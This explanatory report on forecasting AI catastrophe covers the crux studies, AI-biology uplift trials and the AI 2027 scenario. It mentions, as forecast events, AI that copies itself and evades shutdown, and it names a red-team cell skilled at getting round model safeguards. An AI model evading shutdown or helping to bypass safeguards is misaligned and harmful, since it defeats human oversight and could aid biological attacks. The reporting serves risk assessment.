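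Even scientists who can run a joint experiment rarely abandon their theories afterwards. In a survey reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of participants in other adversarial collaborations said at least one side's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said neither side's had, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer.

### Who took part and what they did

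The 11 sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the 2022 tournament and explained their reasons well. Nine were superforecasters and two were subject experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Most were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, or by others in the effective altruism movement.

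Participants forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The median forecast was 25 percent among the concerned participants and 0.10 percent among the sceptics. Because the organisers had picked people who disagreed, this gap is weak evidence of how far apart experts and superforecasters are in general.

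The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, on why this century may be decisive for humanity, and most of them attended three question sessions with AI risk specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

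In a final survey, both sides listed much the same arguments for the sceptics' position, and much the same ones for the concerned position. It is therefore hard to believe that these nine superforecasters hadn't absorbed the case for worrying about AI, as critics had suspected of those in the 2022 tournament. Rosenberg and colleagues call the similarity "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding, but "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because they compared the lists themselves, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

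### How to measure a crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and 4 for forecasts of about an hour. For each question, participants estimated the probability of an event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then calculated what each person's probability of catastrophe would have to be if the event did not happen.

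Suppose a concerned person puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. She gives some warning event a 25 percent chance, and would move to 35 percent if it happened. Her forecast if it doesn't happen must then be 15 percent, because

$$(0.25 \times 0.35) + (0.75 \times 0.15) = 0.20$$

A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12 percent gives the same event a 1 percent chance of happening, and would raise the risk estimate to 1 percent if it did. If it didn't, the estimate would fall to 0.11 percent.

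The first measure, value of information, is the amount a person expects to learn from the answer. Write $U$ for the catastrophe and $C$ for the crux event:

$$\text{VOI} = P(C)\,D\big(P(U|C),\,P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } C)\,D\big(P(U|\text{not } C),\,P(U)\big)$$

$$D(p,q) = p\log_{10}\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_{10}\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

$D(p,q)$ is how much better a forecast of $p$ is expected to score than a forecast of $q$ if $p$ is correct. The score is based on the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. The researchers also express each result as a percentage of the maximum possible, which is the result for a question that would reveal whether the catastrophe occurs.

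| | Concerned person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of the crux event | 25% | 1% |
| Forecast if it happens | 35% | 1% |
| Forecast if it doesn't | 15% | 0.11% |
| Value of information | 0.0093 | 0.00006 |
| Share of the maximum | 4.3% | 1.4% |

The event would multiply the sceptic's forecast by eight, but its value of information is tiny because the sceptic is almost sure it won't happen. Any crux has this problem, because someone whose forecast is 0.1 percent cannot consistently see more than a 10 percent chance of later raising it to 1 percent. A 10 percent chance of that would already justify a forecast of 0.1 percent.

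Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they think a change from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than a change from 15 to 18 percent. But under their formula, the second change is still almost nine times as large as the first, so the share of the maximum is a fairer way to compare the two groups.

The second measure, value of discrimination, is how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people. Their disagreement, with forecasts $a$ and $b$, works out as

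$$G(a,b) = (a-b)\,\log_{10}\frac{a/(1-a)}{b/(1-b)}$$

The value of discrimination is today's disagreement minus the average disagreement expected once the crux resolves. The researchers weight that average by a single probability for the crux event, which they get from the geometric mean of the two people's odds. In the example, odds of 1 to 3 and 1 to 99 combine to a probability of about 5.5 percent. The gap between the two people is now 19.9 percentage points. It would grow to 34 if the event happened and shrink to 14.9 if it didn't, for an average of 15.9. On the logarithmic measure, disagreement falls by 26 percent.

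The sceptic expects the gap to narrow by almost 5 points, because he thinks the event probably won't happen and the concerned person will then drop to 15 percent. The concerned person expects it to narrow by only about 0.2 points. If they had given the event the same probability, neither could expect the gap to narrow at all, since each person's average future forecast has to equal their present one. A crux can therefore bring people closer together, on average, only if they already disagree about how likely the event is.

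### The best cruxes

The next table gives each group's median answers for some of the events. The medians in a row may come from different people.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens: concerned | Catastrophe if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
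| Computing needed for a top result falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 32% | 0.3% |
| An AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software, unasked | 10% | 2% | 30% | 0.21% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Most careful thinkers accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
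| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |

The first crux was the best for narrowing the gap. It was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will reach this conclusion. Of the 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, some version of this question was the strongest crux for 49. It would remove about 5 percent of the median pair's disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as a narrowing from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, but they get the second figure by applying the logarithmic percentage to the gap in points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7.

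Most of the expected narrowing comes from the case where evaluators find nothing. The concerned participants would then be a little less worried, because several more years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's forecast tenfold, but the sceptics thought it very unlikely.

Concerned participants disagreed about whether a positive finding would be bad news. One would lower their estimate of the risk from 60 percent to 3, mainly because an AI that openly showed such abilities to its testers would probably be well behaved. Others would become more worried, because dangerous AI would have arrived sooner than they expected. People on the same side can interpret a result in opposite ways, so a ministry can't assume that a warning sign will settle an argument just because everyone agreed to watch for it.

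The answer to the question about alignment researchers would be expected to widen the gap. One concerned participant would fall from 30 to 15 percent if the researchers became less worried, and rise to about 34 percent if they didn't. The sceptic in the median pair would not change their estimate in either case. Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people whose judgement it already trusted, and the sceptics' most informative question by 2030 was whether superforecasters would become more worried.

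Six questions had no informational value for the median person on either side, including the one on US growth and one on whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before their release. This negative result is useful because public arguments about AI risk often depend on such matters. But better cruxes may exist. In a related experiment with eight superforecasters, questions developed through structured interviews with experts were on average nine times as informative about extinction risk as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

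### How far views moved

By the end of the project, the concerned participants' median forecast had fallen from 25 percent to 20, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10 percent to 0.12. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that March. Those three would probably have lowered their forecasts even without the project.

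One sceptic did revise a forecast by thinking about cruxes. This person estimated a 50 percent chance that events in the next seven years would change the forecast, almost certainly upwards, then realised that the forecast must already be too low and multiplied it by ten. The reasoning was sound, although the new forecast was still only one in ten million.

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study objected that its focus on extinction was misleading, because other extremely bad outcomes were perhaps five times as likely. Answers to another question suggest that this explains only part of the gap between the concerned participants and the sceptics. When asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the concerned gave a median probability of 32 percent and the sceptics 1 percent. The ratio is much smaller than for existential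 catastrophe, but the gap in percentage points is larger.

The groups seemed to disagree less when they considered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in typical well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale (the median country scored about 5.7 in 2020–2022).

| When AI first causes one of these harms | Concerned | Sceptics |
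|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that both groups see a substantial risk, 40 percent for the concerned and 30 percent for the sceptics, but spread it differently over time. The agreement is weaker than those totals suggest, because the groups were probably thinking of different harms, for which a government would prepare very differently. For the period before 2100, where participants gave separate estimates for each harm, the concerned put most of the risk on extinction, while the sceptics put almost all of it on low well-being and well under a tenth of a percent on extinction.

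### Why they disagreed

The researchers trace the disagreement partly to different comparisons with the past. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes and how long humanity has survived, while the concerned started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. One concerned participant cut a forecast by less than a quarter, from 22.9 percent to 17.5 percent, after learning that our species' record of wiping out other human species was less bleak than expected.

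A second explanation is that the two groups placed the burden of proof on different outcomes. Many sceptics thought of extinction as the end of a long chain of unlikely steps, while many concerned participants thought of survival that way. Suppose five things must all go wrong for humanity to die out, and each has a 25 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The risk is then $0.25^5$, or about 0.1 percent. Now suppose five things must all go right for humanity to survive, each with a 95 percent chance. The risk is then $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23 percent. People can therefore end up near either group's median without an extreme opinion about any single step, depending mostly on which outcome they think needs explaining.

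The answers about cruxes also support this explanation, because they show that the concerned group was more willing to rely on argument while the sceptics wanted to see something happen. A theoretical solution to alignment would cut the concerned group's median forecast to 2 percent and leave the sceptics' forecast unchanged, whereas a practical demonstration of dangerous abilities would multiply the sceptics' forecast by ten.

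Different expectations about the pace of change explain less of the disagreement than they first seem to. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically important mental work. They disagreed about when AI would then displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median date was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics, who expected robotics, the last difficult tasks and adoption to take much longer.

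Sceptics and concerned participants remained far apart even when both assumed rapid change, which suggests that pace was not their main disagreement. Assuming that the world economy grows by more than 15 percent in some year by 2070, the median sceptic gave a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe and the median concerned participant gave 26 percent. This test is imperfect because the question excluded output from AI that humans did not control, so some participants took such growth as a sign that people had kept AI under control. But the gap was even wider, 0.21 percent against 30 percent, when participants assumed that AI had started improving AI software without being asked.

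All three explanations come from reading the discussions afterwards, and the study was not designed to separate them. Asking the same people about an unrelated technology would help. If the sceptics again discounted theoretical arguments and the concerned participants again relied on them, the disagreement would seem to come more from general habits of reasoning than from anything specific to AI.

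### How fragile the answers are

Each group had only 11 people, so the ranking of most cruxes could easily have come out differently. The researchers checked this by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 from the participants, allowing repeats. A few questions stayed near the top for the concerned group, including the one about alignment researchers, but much of the sceptics' ranking was noise.

The conditional forecasts were also unstable. One question asked about two AI disasters within three years of each other, the second much larger than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said this would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37 percent. In the longer forecasts, the figure was 17 percent, lower than the group's starting point. People may have needed more than ten minutes to consider that such a disaster might frighten governments into acting.

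Another question was whether, by 2030, AI would supply the key pieces of a solution to one of Hilbert's unsolved mathematical problems, a Millennium Prize problem or the Collatz conjecture. The sceptics gave this a 20 percent chance and the concerned 10 percent. The participants' conditional forecasts implied that the answer would barely narrow the gap between the groups. The median concerned participant expected to put the risk at 20 percent after such a solution and about 24 percent without one, while the sceptics expected to put it at 0.12 and 0.10 percent respectively. But people may not change their minds as they predicted. The concerned group expected new AI policies to make little difference to its forecasts, yet three of its members lowered theirs within weeks because of the political reaction to GPT-4.

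Most of the questions run until 2030, when the researchers can score both groups' short-range forecasts. The published study uses aliases for participants, so the public can't check whether they change their minds as they said they would. But the organisers know who the participants are and could ask them for new forecasts as each crux resolves.

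## AI and biological weapons: a red-team study, a laboratory trial and forecasts of both

Most of the cruxes from the 2023 project will not resolve until 2030, but researchers studying AI and biological weapons already have some answers. Since 2023 they have used a red-team exercise, a survey of conditional forecasts and a randomised laboratory trial to test the judgement that language models make biological attacks easier. A panel of forecasters also predicted the trial's results before seeing them.

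Experts expected AI to take years longer than it did to match specialists on difficult virology questions. Forecasters then greatly overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory.

"Uplift" is how much access to an AI system improves people's success at a task. Measuring it requires a comparison group, because someone who succeeds with a language model might have done just as well with a search engine.

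### RAND's role-playing teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND red-team exercise in which 15 teams, or "cells", played attackers planning to use a biological weapon. The 12 main cells had three researchers each and were divided among four scenarios. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, as a comparison group, and the other two also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. The cells had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend at most 80 hours on it.

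Eight experts judged the plans. Four scored how feasible the biology was and four scored the operation, on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They then met to discuss each plan, beginning with whoever had given it the lowest score, and scored it again. RAND combined the two results into a viability score, using the geometric mean:

$$\text{viability} = \sqrt{\text{biological feasibility} \times \text{operational feasibility}}$$

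An attack fails if either its operation or its biology fails, so the geometric mean of the two scores makes more sense than an ordinary average. An ordinary average would let a good half of a plan make up for a hopeless half. One cell scored 4.50 for its operation but only 1.25 for its biology, which gives a geometric mean of 2.37 and an ordinary average of 2.88.

The main cells with a model averaged 3.30 and those without one averaged 3.52. The difference of 0.22 points was far from statistically significant ($p = 0.64$). If the models had no effect, a gap at least this large would turn up about 64 percent of the time.

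This result can't rule out a useful amount of help. Based on the published scores, the 95 percent confidence interval for the models' effect runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. A full point of improvement would have lifted a typical plan out of the category RAND called "untenable", but an exercise of this size would have had only about an even chance of detecting it.

The trouble was partly that RAND had only four plans to compare with eight, and partly that the teams differed so much. All three extra cells had a model, yet their scores ranged from 1.25 to 5.24. The two that scored 1.25 and 2.12 had members with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. The third consisted of people skilled at getting round models' safeguards, and it scored highest of all. Its members owed this mainly to careful reading of published research, not to the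 model. Their score is slightly inflated, because only four experts scored the plan and they skipped the discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. When teams with the same kind of help can differ by four points, comparing a few teams can't reveal an effect of half a point. RAND could have reduced the problem by having each team plan one scenario with a model and another without, though the teams would then have learned from their first attempt.

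One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the internet. The exercise therefore tested the models with their safeguards in place, and it provides little evidence of what the models could have contributed without them.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of 2023 could not help plan a biological attack. The low scores support this better than the comparison between the groups does. No plan, with or without a model, reached the "satisfactory" range that starts at 7, and the teams never had to attempt the laboratory work. Mouton and colleagues also report that of 209,706 terrorist attacks recorded over about fifty years, 36 involved a biological weapon, or about 0.02 percent (the report misprints this as 0.0001 percent), and the median number of deaths was zero. This base rate is a good reason to start from a low estimate, but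 all those attackers worked without capable AI, so it can't show how much difference AI would make.

### The 2025 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* examines how much AI would change the risk. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert said 0.3 percent.

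The experts then forecast the risk if language models gained each of 13 abilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. If a model did this by early 2026, the median expert would put the risk at 1.5 percent, five times as high. Some of the other abilities raised the forecast by a similar amount, and the generalists gave similar answers.

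Most respondents expected no model to match the top virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, then gave the test to OpenAI's model o3 and found that it had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey.

An expert whose answers matched both medians could have given a model at most a 20 percent chance of passing in time without contradicting herself, by the same arithmetic that limited the sceptics' cruxes in the 2023 project. When she learned that one had passed, she should have been alarmed and raised her estimate from 0.3 to about 1.5 percent.

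The respondents were more hopeful about safeguards. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living virus. That estimate fell to 0.4 percent if, in addition, developers kept their best models' weights private and stopped users from tricking the models into helping, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Together, the two measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

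These figures are useful for deciding which safeguards to develop, but nobody tested the safeguards. The forecast also assumes that the measures are in place everywhere that matters. It does not cover models that anyone can download and modify, which the first measure excludes.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

A test score is only indirect evidence about attacks, because answering a question is different from doing an experiment. Earlier hands-on studies, including the Los Alamos National Laboratory pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study, run by the non-profit Active Site.

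The trial took place from June to August 2025. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 added in the last weeks. Their developers' safety filters were off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, then 39 four-hour sessions to work through a series of tasks using low-risk materials. They had equipment but no instruction. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

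The trial's main measure was how many people completed all three "core" tasks, which stood in for the main stages of making a virus. The table shows that result and the success rates for single tasks in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
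| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The bottom row compares five successes with four. One or two more in either group would have reversed the order or widened the gap, so the difference is not good evidence that the models lowered the success rate. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with the models having cut the rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

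Active Site chose the number of participants assuming that 18.8 percent would succeed without models and 40.4 percent with them. Both figures were far too high, so the trial was too small to give as clear an answer as planned. Even if the models had tripled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 73 percent chance of detecting the effect.

After the main comparison proved uninformative, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI models also got further at nearly every intermediate step. The pooled estimate uses more of the data than the main comparison, but it deserves some caution because the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had finished. Models from mid-2025 probably gave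 beginners a little help, and help on the scale many people feared is unlikely.

Help with one task may also do little to improve someone's chance of completing the whole sequence. The models appeared to help most with growing cells, which most people could do anyway. Most participants failed at assembling DNA or producing the virus, so someone who grew cells because of AI would usually still have failed later.

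### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues give the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks. The last column shows the forecast with models divided by the forecast without them.

| | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio |
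|---|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median forecast of 27 percent was far too high. If the true success rate had been 27 percent, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The trial was too small to show whether the models helped at all, but it was large enough to refute the typical forecast of how many people would succeed with them.

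Superforecasters came closest, with forecasts of 8 and 16 percent, and the 30 biosecurity experts fell between them and the virologists. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, partly because there were few virologists. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters at random, the groups kept the same order in more than three-quarters of the samples, which is moderate evidence that the order was not due to chance.

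The ranking also depends on the quantity being forecast. The superforecasters were the better guide to how many beginners would succeed, which the virologists greatly overestimated, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their everyday work is to learn. But the virologists may have been better at forecasting how much AI adds. Their two medians imply that models would multiply success by only 1.3, close to the pooled estimate of 1.42, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The trial measured this ratio too imprecisely to settle the comparison, and its confidence interval includes even the median forecaster's 2.3.

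### How the risk estimates moved

The same panel estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3 percent, which is oddly low given the earlier survey. The median expert in that survey had said the risk would rise to 1.5 percent if AI matched the top virologists, and o3 had done so at least four months before Active Site approached the institute about these forecasts in August 2025. The second panel was also asked about a slightly broader event, which should if anything have made its estimate higher.

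The panels had different members, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. Some members of the second panel may not have known about o3's score, or may have trusted the test less. But the comparison gives some reason to doubt that experts respond to a warning sign as strongly as they say they will. Asking the first panel again after April 2025 would have been an easy way to check this properly.

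Three months after their first forecasts, 65 of the 77 answered a second survey, knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18 to 0.10 percent.

The direction is sensible, since most of them had just learned that AI helped less than they thought. One year's outcome can't show whether 0.2 percent is more accurate than 0.3 percent.

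The change was also small compared with the disagreement among the forecasters. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 percent or less and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high. Forecasts were much closer together in the second survey. Parry and colleagues describe this as growing consensus, but the respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, and people may move towards the middle of a group to avoid standing out. Showing the results to half the panel, and the other forecasts to everyone, would have helped to separate the effect of the results from that of conformity.

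Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to consider a larger effect, in which a repeat of the trial with 2026 models found that 25 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5 percent of those without it. The median forecaster would then put the outbreak risk at 0.7 percent, a little more than twice the original estimate, even though AI had made beginners five times as likely to succeed. If half of the participants could do the core tasks, the median estimate would be 1.3 percent.

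It makes sense for the risk to rise more slowly than the success rate. Beginners are only one possible source of an outbreak. Trained scientists, governments and laboratory accidents are others, and a beginner who can do the laboratory work still needs a motive, materials and the luck not to be caught. For example, if beginners account for a share $s$ of the risk, and their part of it grows fivefold while the rest stays the same, the total grows by a factor of

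$$(1-s) + 5s = 1 + 4s$$

The forecasters' increase from 0.3 to 0.7 percent is a factor of 2.33, which corresponds to beginners accounting for one-third of the risk. Someone who thinks they account for a tenth should raise the estimate by only 40 percent after the same result. A red team could usefully challenge estimates of this share, because much of the disagreement about what such trials mean for policy depends on it.

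The two surveys together suggest that experts treated the virology test as a rough substitute for laboratory skill. The earlier panel put the risk at 1.5 percent if AI passed the test, while the later panel put it at 1.3 percent if half the participants completed the actual laboratory work. A good score on written questions should be much weaker evidence of danger than success in the laboratory.

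### Why people made both mistakes

Underestimating AI's test scores is consistent with overestimating its practical help, because the two errors are about different things. To predict a test score, a forecaster has to judge how fast models are improving, and people have often underestimated this, as in the 2022 tournament. A question that only a specialist can answer isn't necessarily hard for a model that has read most of the specialist literature, but forecasters can easily assume it is.

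To predict how much a model will help in practice, a forecaster has to judge how well a beginner can use it. The beginner must know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and then do the work by hand. Experts write the questions in a test like the virology one, so it doesn't measure whether a beginner would know what to ask.

Participants' experience in the Active Site trial fits this explanation. Forty percent of those with models never uploaded a picture of their work to the AI. People who used the models more were not noticeably better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video shows what careful handling looks like. Between the second week and the eighth, as the work got harder, people with models came to think the models had helped them less. Those without models became more convinced that models would have helped, which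 was the same mistake the forecasters made.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful comparison because it used models from the same period. The study gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for some. The available models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had no AI and less time.

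The two studies' ratios aren't strictly comparable, because one measures accuracy on questions and the other measures success in a laboratory. Still, the bottom of the range in this study is slightly above the top of the range for laboratory tasks. AI helped beginners a great deal with answering questions and probably only a little with experiments.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the models working alone often did better than the people using them. Some participants must have rejected or spoiled correct answers, or never asked for them. The pattern may not be limited to beginners. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a survey in which working scientists used AI heavily but found it less helpful in lab work.

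The two mistakes can offset each other and go unnoticed in an estimate of overall risk. Suppose one person gives a 10 percent chance that a model will soon master virology questions, and a 50 percent chance that this would make beginners capable. Another person is sure the model will master them, but sees only a 5 percent chance that this would make beginners capable. Both put the overall chance at 5 percent, so they would appear to agree in a survey that asked only for the total. After the news about o3, however, the first person's estimate should rise to 50 percent, while the second's should not change. Asking about each step separately would reveal this difference before the news arrived.

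### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) shows that the trial's result was partly due to shortcomings of the 2025 models. Some people had taken the result as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from practice, in which case better models might not help beginners much. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, focusing on DNA assembly. Part of that task is a planning problem that people can solve on a computer before touching any equipment.

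Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve completed the task, so the success rate at the hands-on part was about 41 percent (12 of 29), not the 21 percent (12 of 56) that the original count implied.

If all 60 had begun with a correct plan and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 32 percent of the people with models would have completed this task, instead of 16 percent. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who got the plan right may also have been more capable at the bench, but it suggests that correct advice could have mattered a good deal. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and handle badly worded questions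 better.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that policymakers rely too much on inexperience as a protection. This is an expert judgement based on their own and their colleagues' years in laboratories, not the result of a test. The trial supports them on growing cells. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be difficult for people without a teacher, but more than half of those with only the internet managed it. The trial supports them less on the whole sequence, which about 94 percent of participants failed to complete after 156 hours in a well-equipped laboratory.

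### Newer models and the next trial

The published trial with the newest models involved trained biologists instead of beginners, and they wrote plans instead of doing experiments. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported it in April 2026. The participants had doctorates in biology but no background in weapons, and they had up to 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure for a demanding virology task. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

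| Group | Number of people or runs | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

People using Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group with only the internet, but even the best procedure had two critical errors. Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat an average below 1.8 as a notable result. As in Zhang and colleagues' study, the AI did about as well without a person as with one.

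The differences between groups in the table may not reflect a trend. People with Opus 4.6 made more errors than people with its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The newer model may have been less helpful, but the Opus 4.5 group also had four days to fit in their 16 hours while the others had three, and groups of only ten people can easily differ by chance.

In a second exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario, much as RAND's teams had done with 2023 models. Outside experts judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They also noticed that the model tended to elaborate on participants' unworkable ideas instead of challenging them. Anthropic reports no comparison group, so the graders had to guess how much of each plan came from the AI.

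None of these trials shows how much a model from late 2026 would help a beginner in a laboratory. In an essay for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, explains that it took four people more than a year to organise and cost $1.9 million, and that developers released four leading models while it was under way. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year to check how well the quicker written tests predict practical help. This would work only for models whose safeguards the developer can still tighten after release. Righetti also warns that a trial may understate the danger, because people outside it have longer to learn how to use the models and may build better tools around them.

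After seeing the 2025 results, the median respondent on Parry and colleagues' panel expected 7 percent of people with models to complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent if it did so in 2030. For 2026, half of the respondents gave figures between 6 and 7.5 percent. They answered before Rodriguez and colleagues found how many failures began with bad advice that newer models no longer give. That finding is a reason to expect a higher completion rate than the panel forecast.

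Their close agreement is also a poor guide to how near the result will be. With 77 people in the group, five successes is the only outcome that gives a rate between 6 and 7.5 percent. Even if the true success rate were exactly 7 percent, the chance of that outcome would be less than one in five.

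## AI 2027: a scenario built with exercises and forecasts, then challenged by critics

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which AI overtakes people at almost everything during 2027. It drew on tabletop exercises, numerical forecasts and comments from more than a hundred reviewers. Critics publicly examined the forecasts and found errors, and the team moved its dates later. By November 2026 the team had returned them to 2027 because of new evidence.

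### How the team built the scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. He and three colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with events up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that draft and repeated the process. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the result as a story.

In the story, AI agents are clumsy in 2025 and start to automate coding in early 2026 at OpenBrain, a fictional American company. By spring 2027 OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. China steals a copy. The AI speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence follows within the year. AI kills humanity in the "race" ending, while people survive in the "slowdown" ending.

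About 25 tabletop exercises informed the scenario, and the AI Futures Project later reported more than 30 on its *About Us* page. In each exercise, 8 to 14 players spend four hours working out what happens after April 2027, when the superhuman coder exists and China has its copy. Players have included AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists. The exercise starts in April 2027 because the team thought this was the last point at which its story was "anywhere close to a robust prediction". It expected governments to consider extreme moves after that.

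The dates came from separate forecasts of when the superhuman coder would arrive and how quickly AI would improve afterwards. FutureSearch, an outside forecasting group, contributed its own estimates. The reviewers included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about current AI, though being listed as a reviewer means only that a person commented. The team also offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for writing a good rival scenario.

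### What the year in the title meant

The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median estimates were later. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance to 2026, 20 percent to 2027, 15 percent to 2028 and 10 percent to 2029, and spreads the other 45 percent over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and there is an 80 percent chance that 2027 is wrong.

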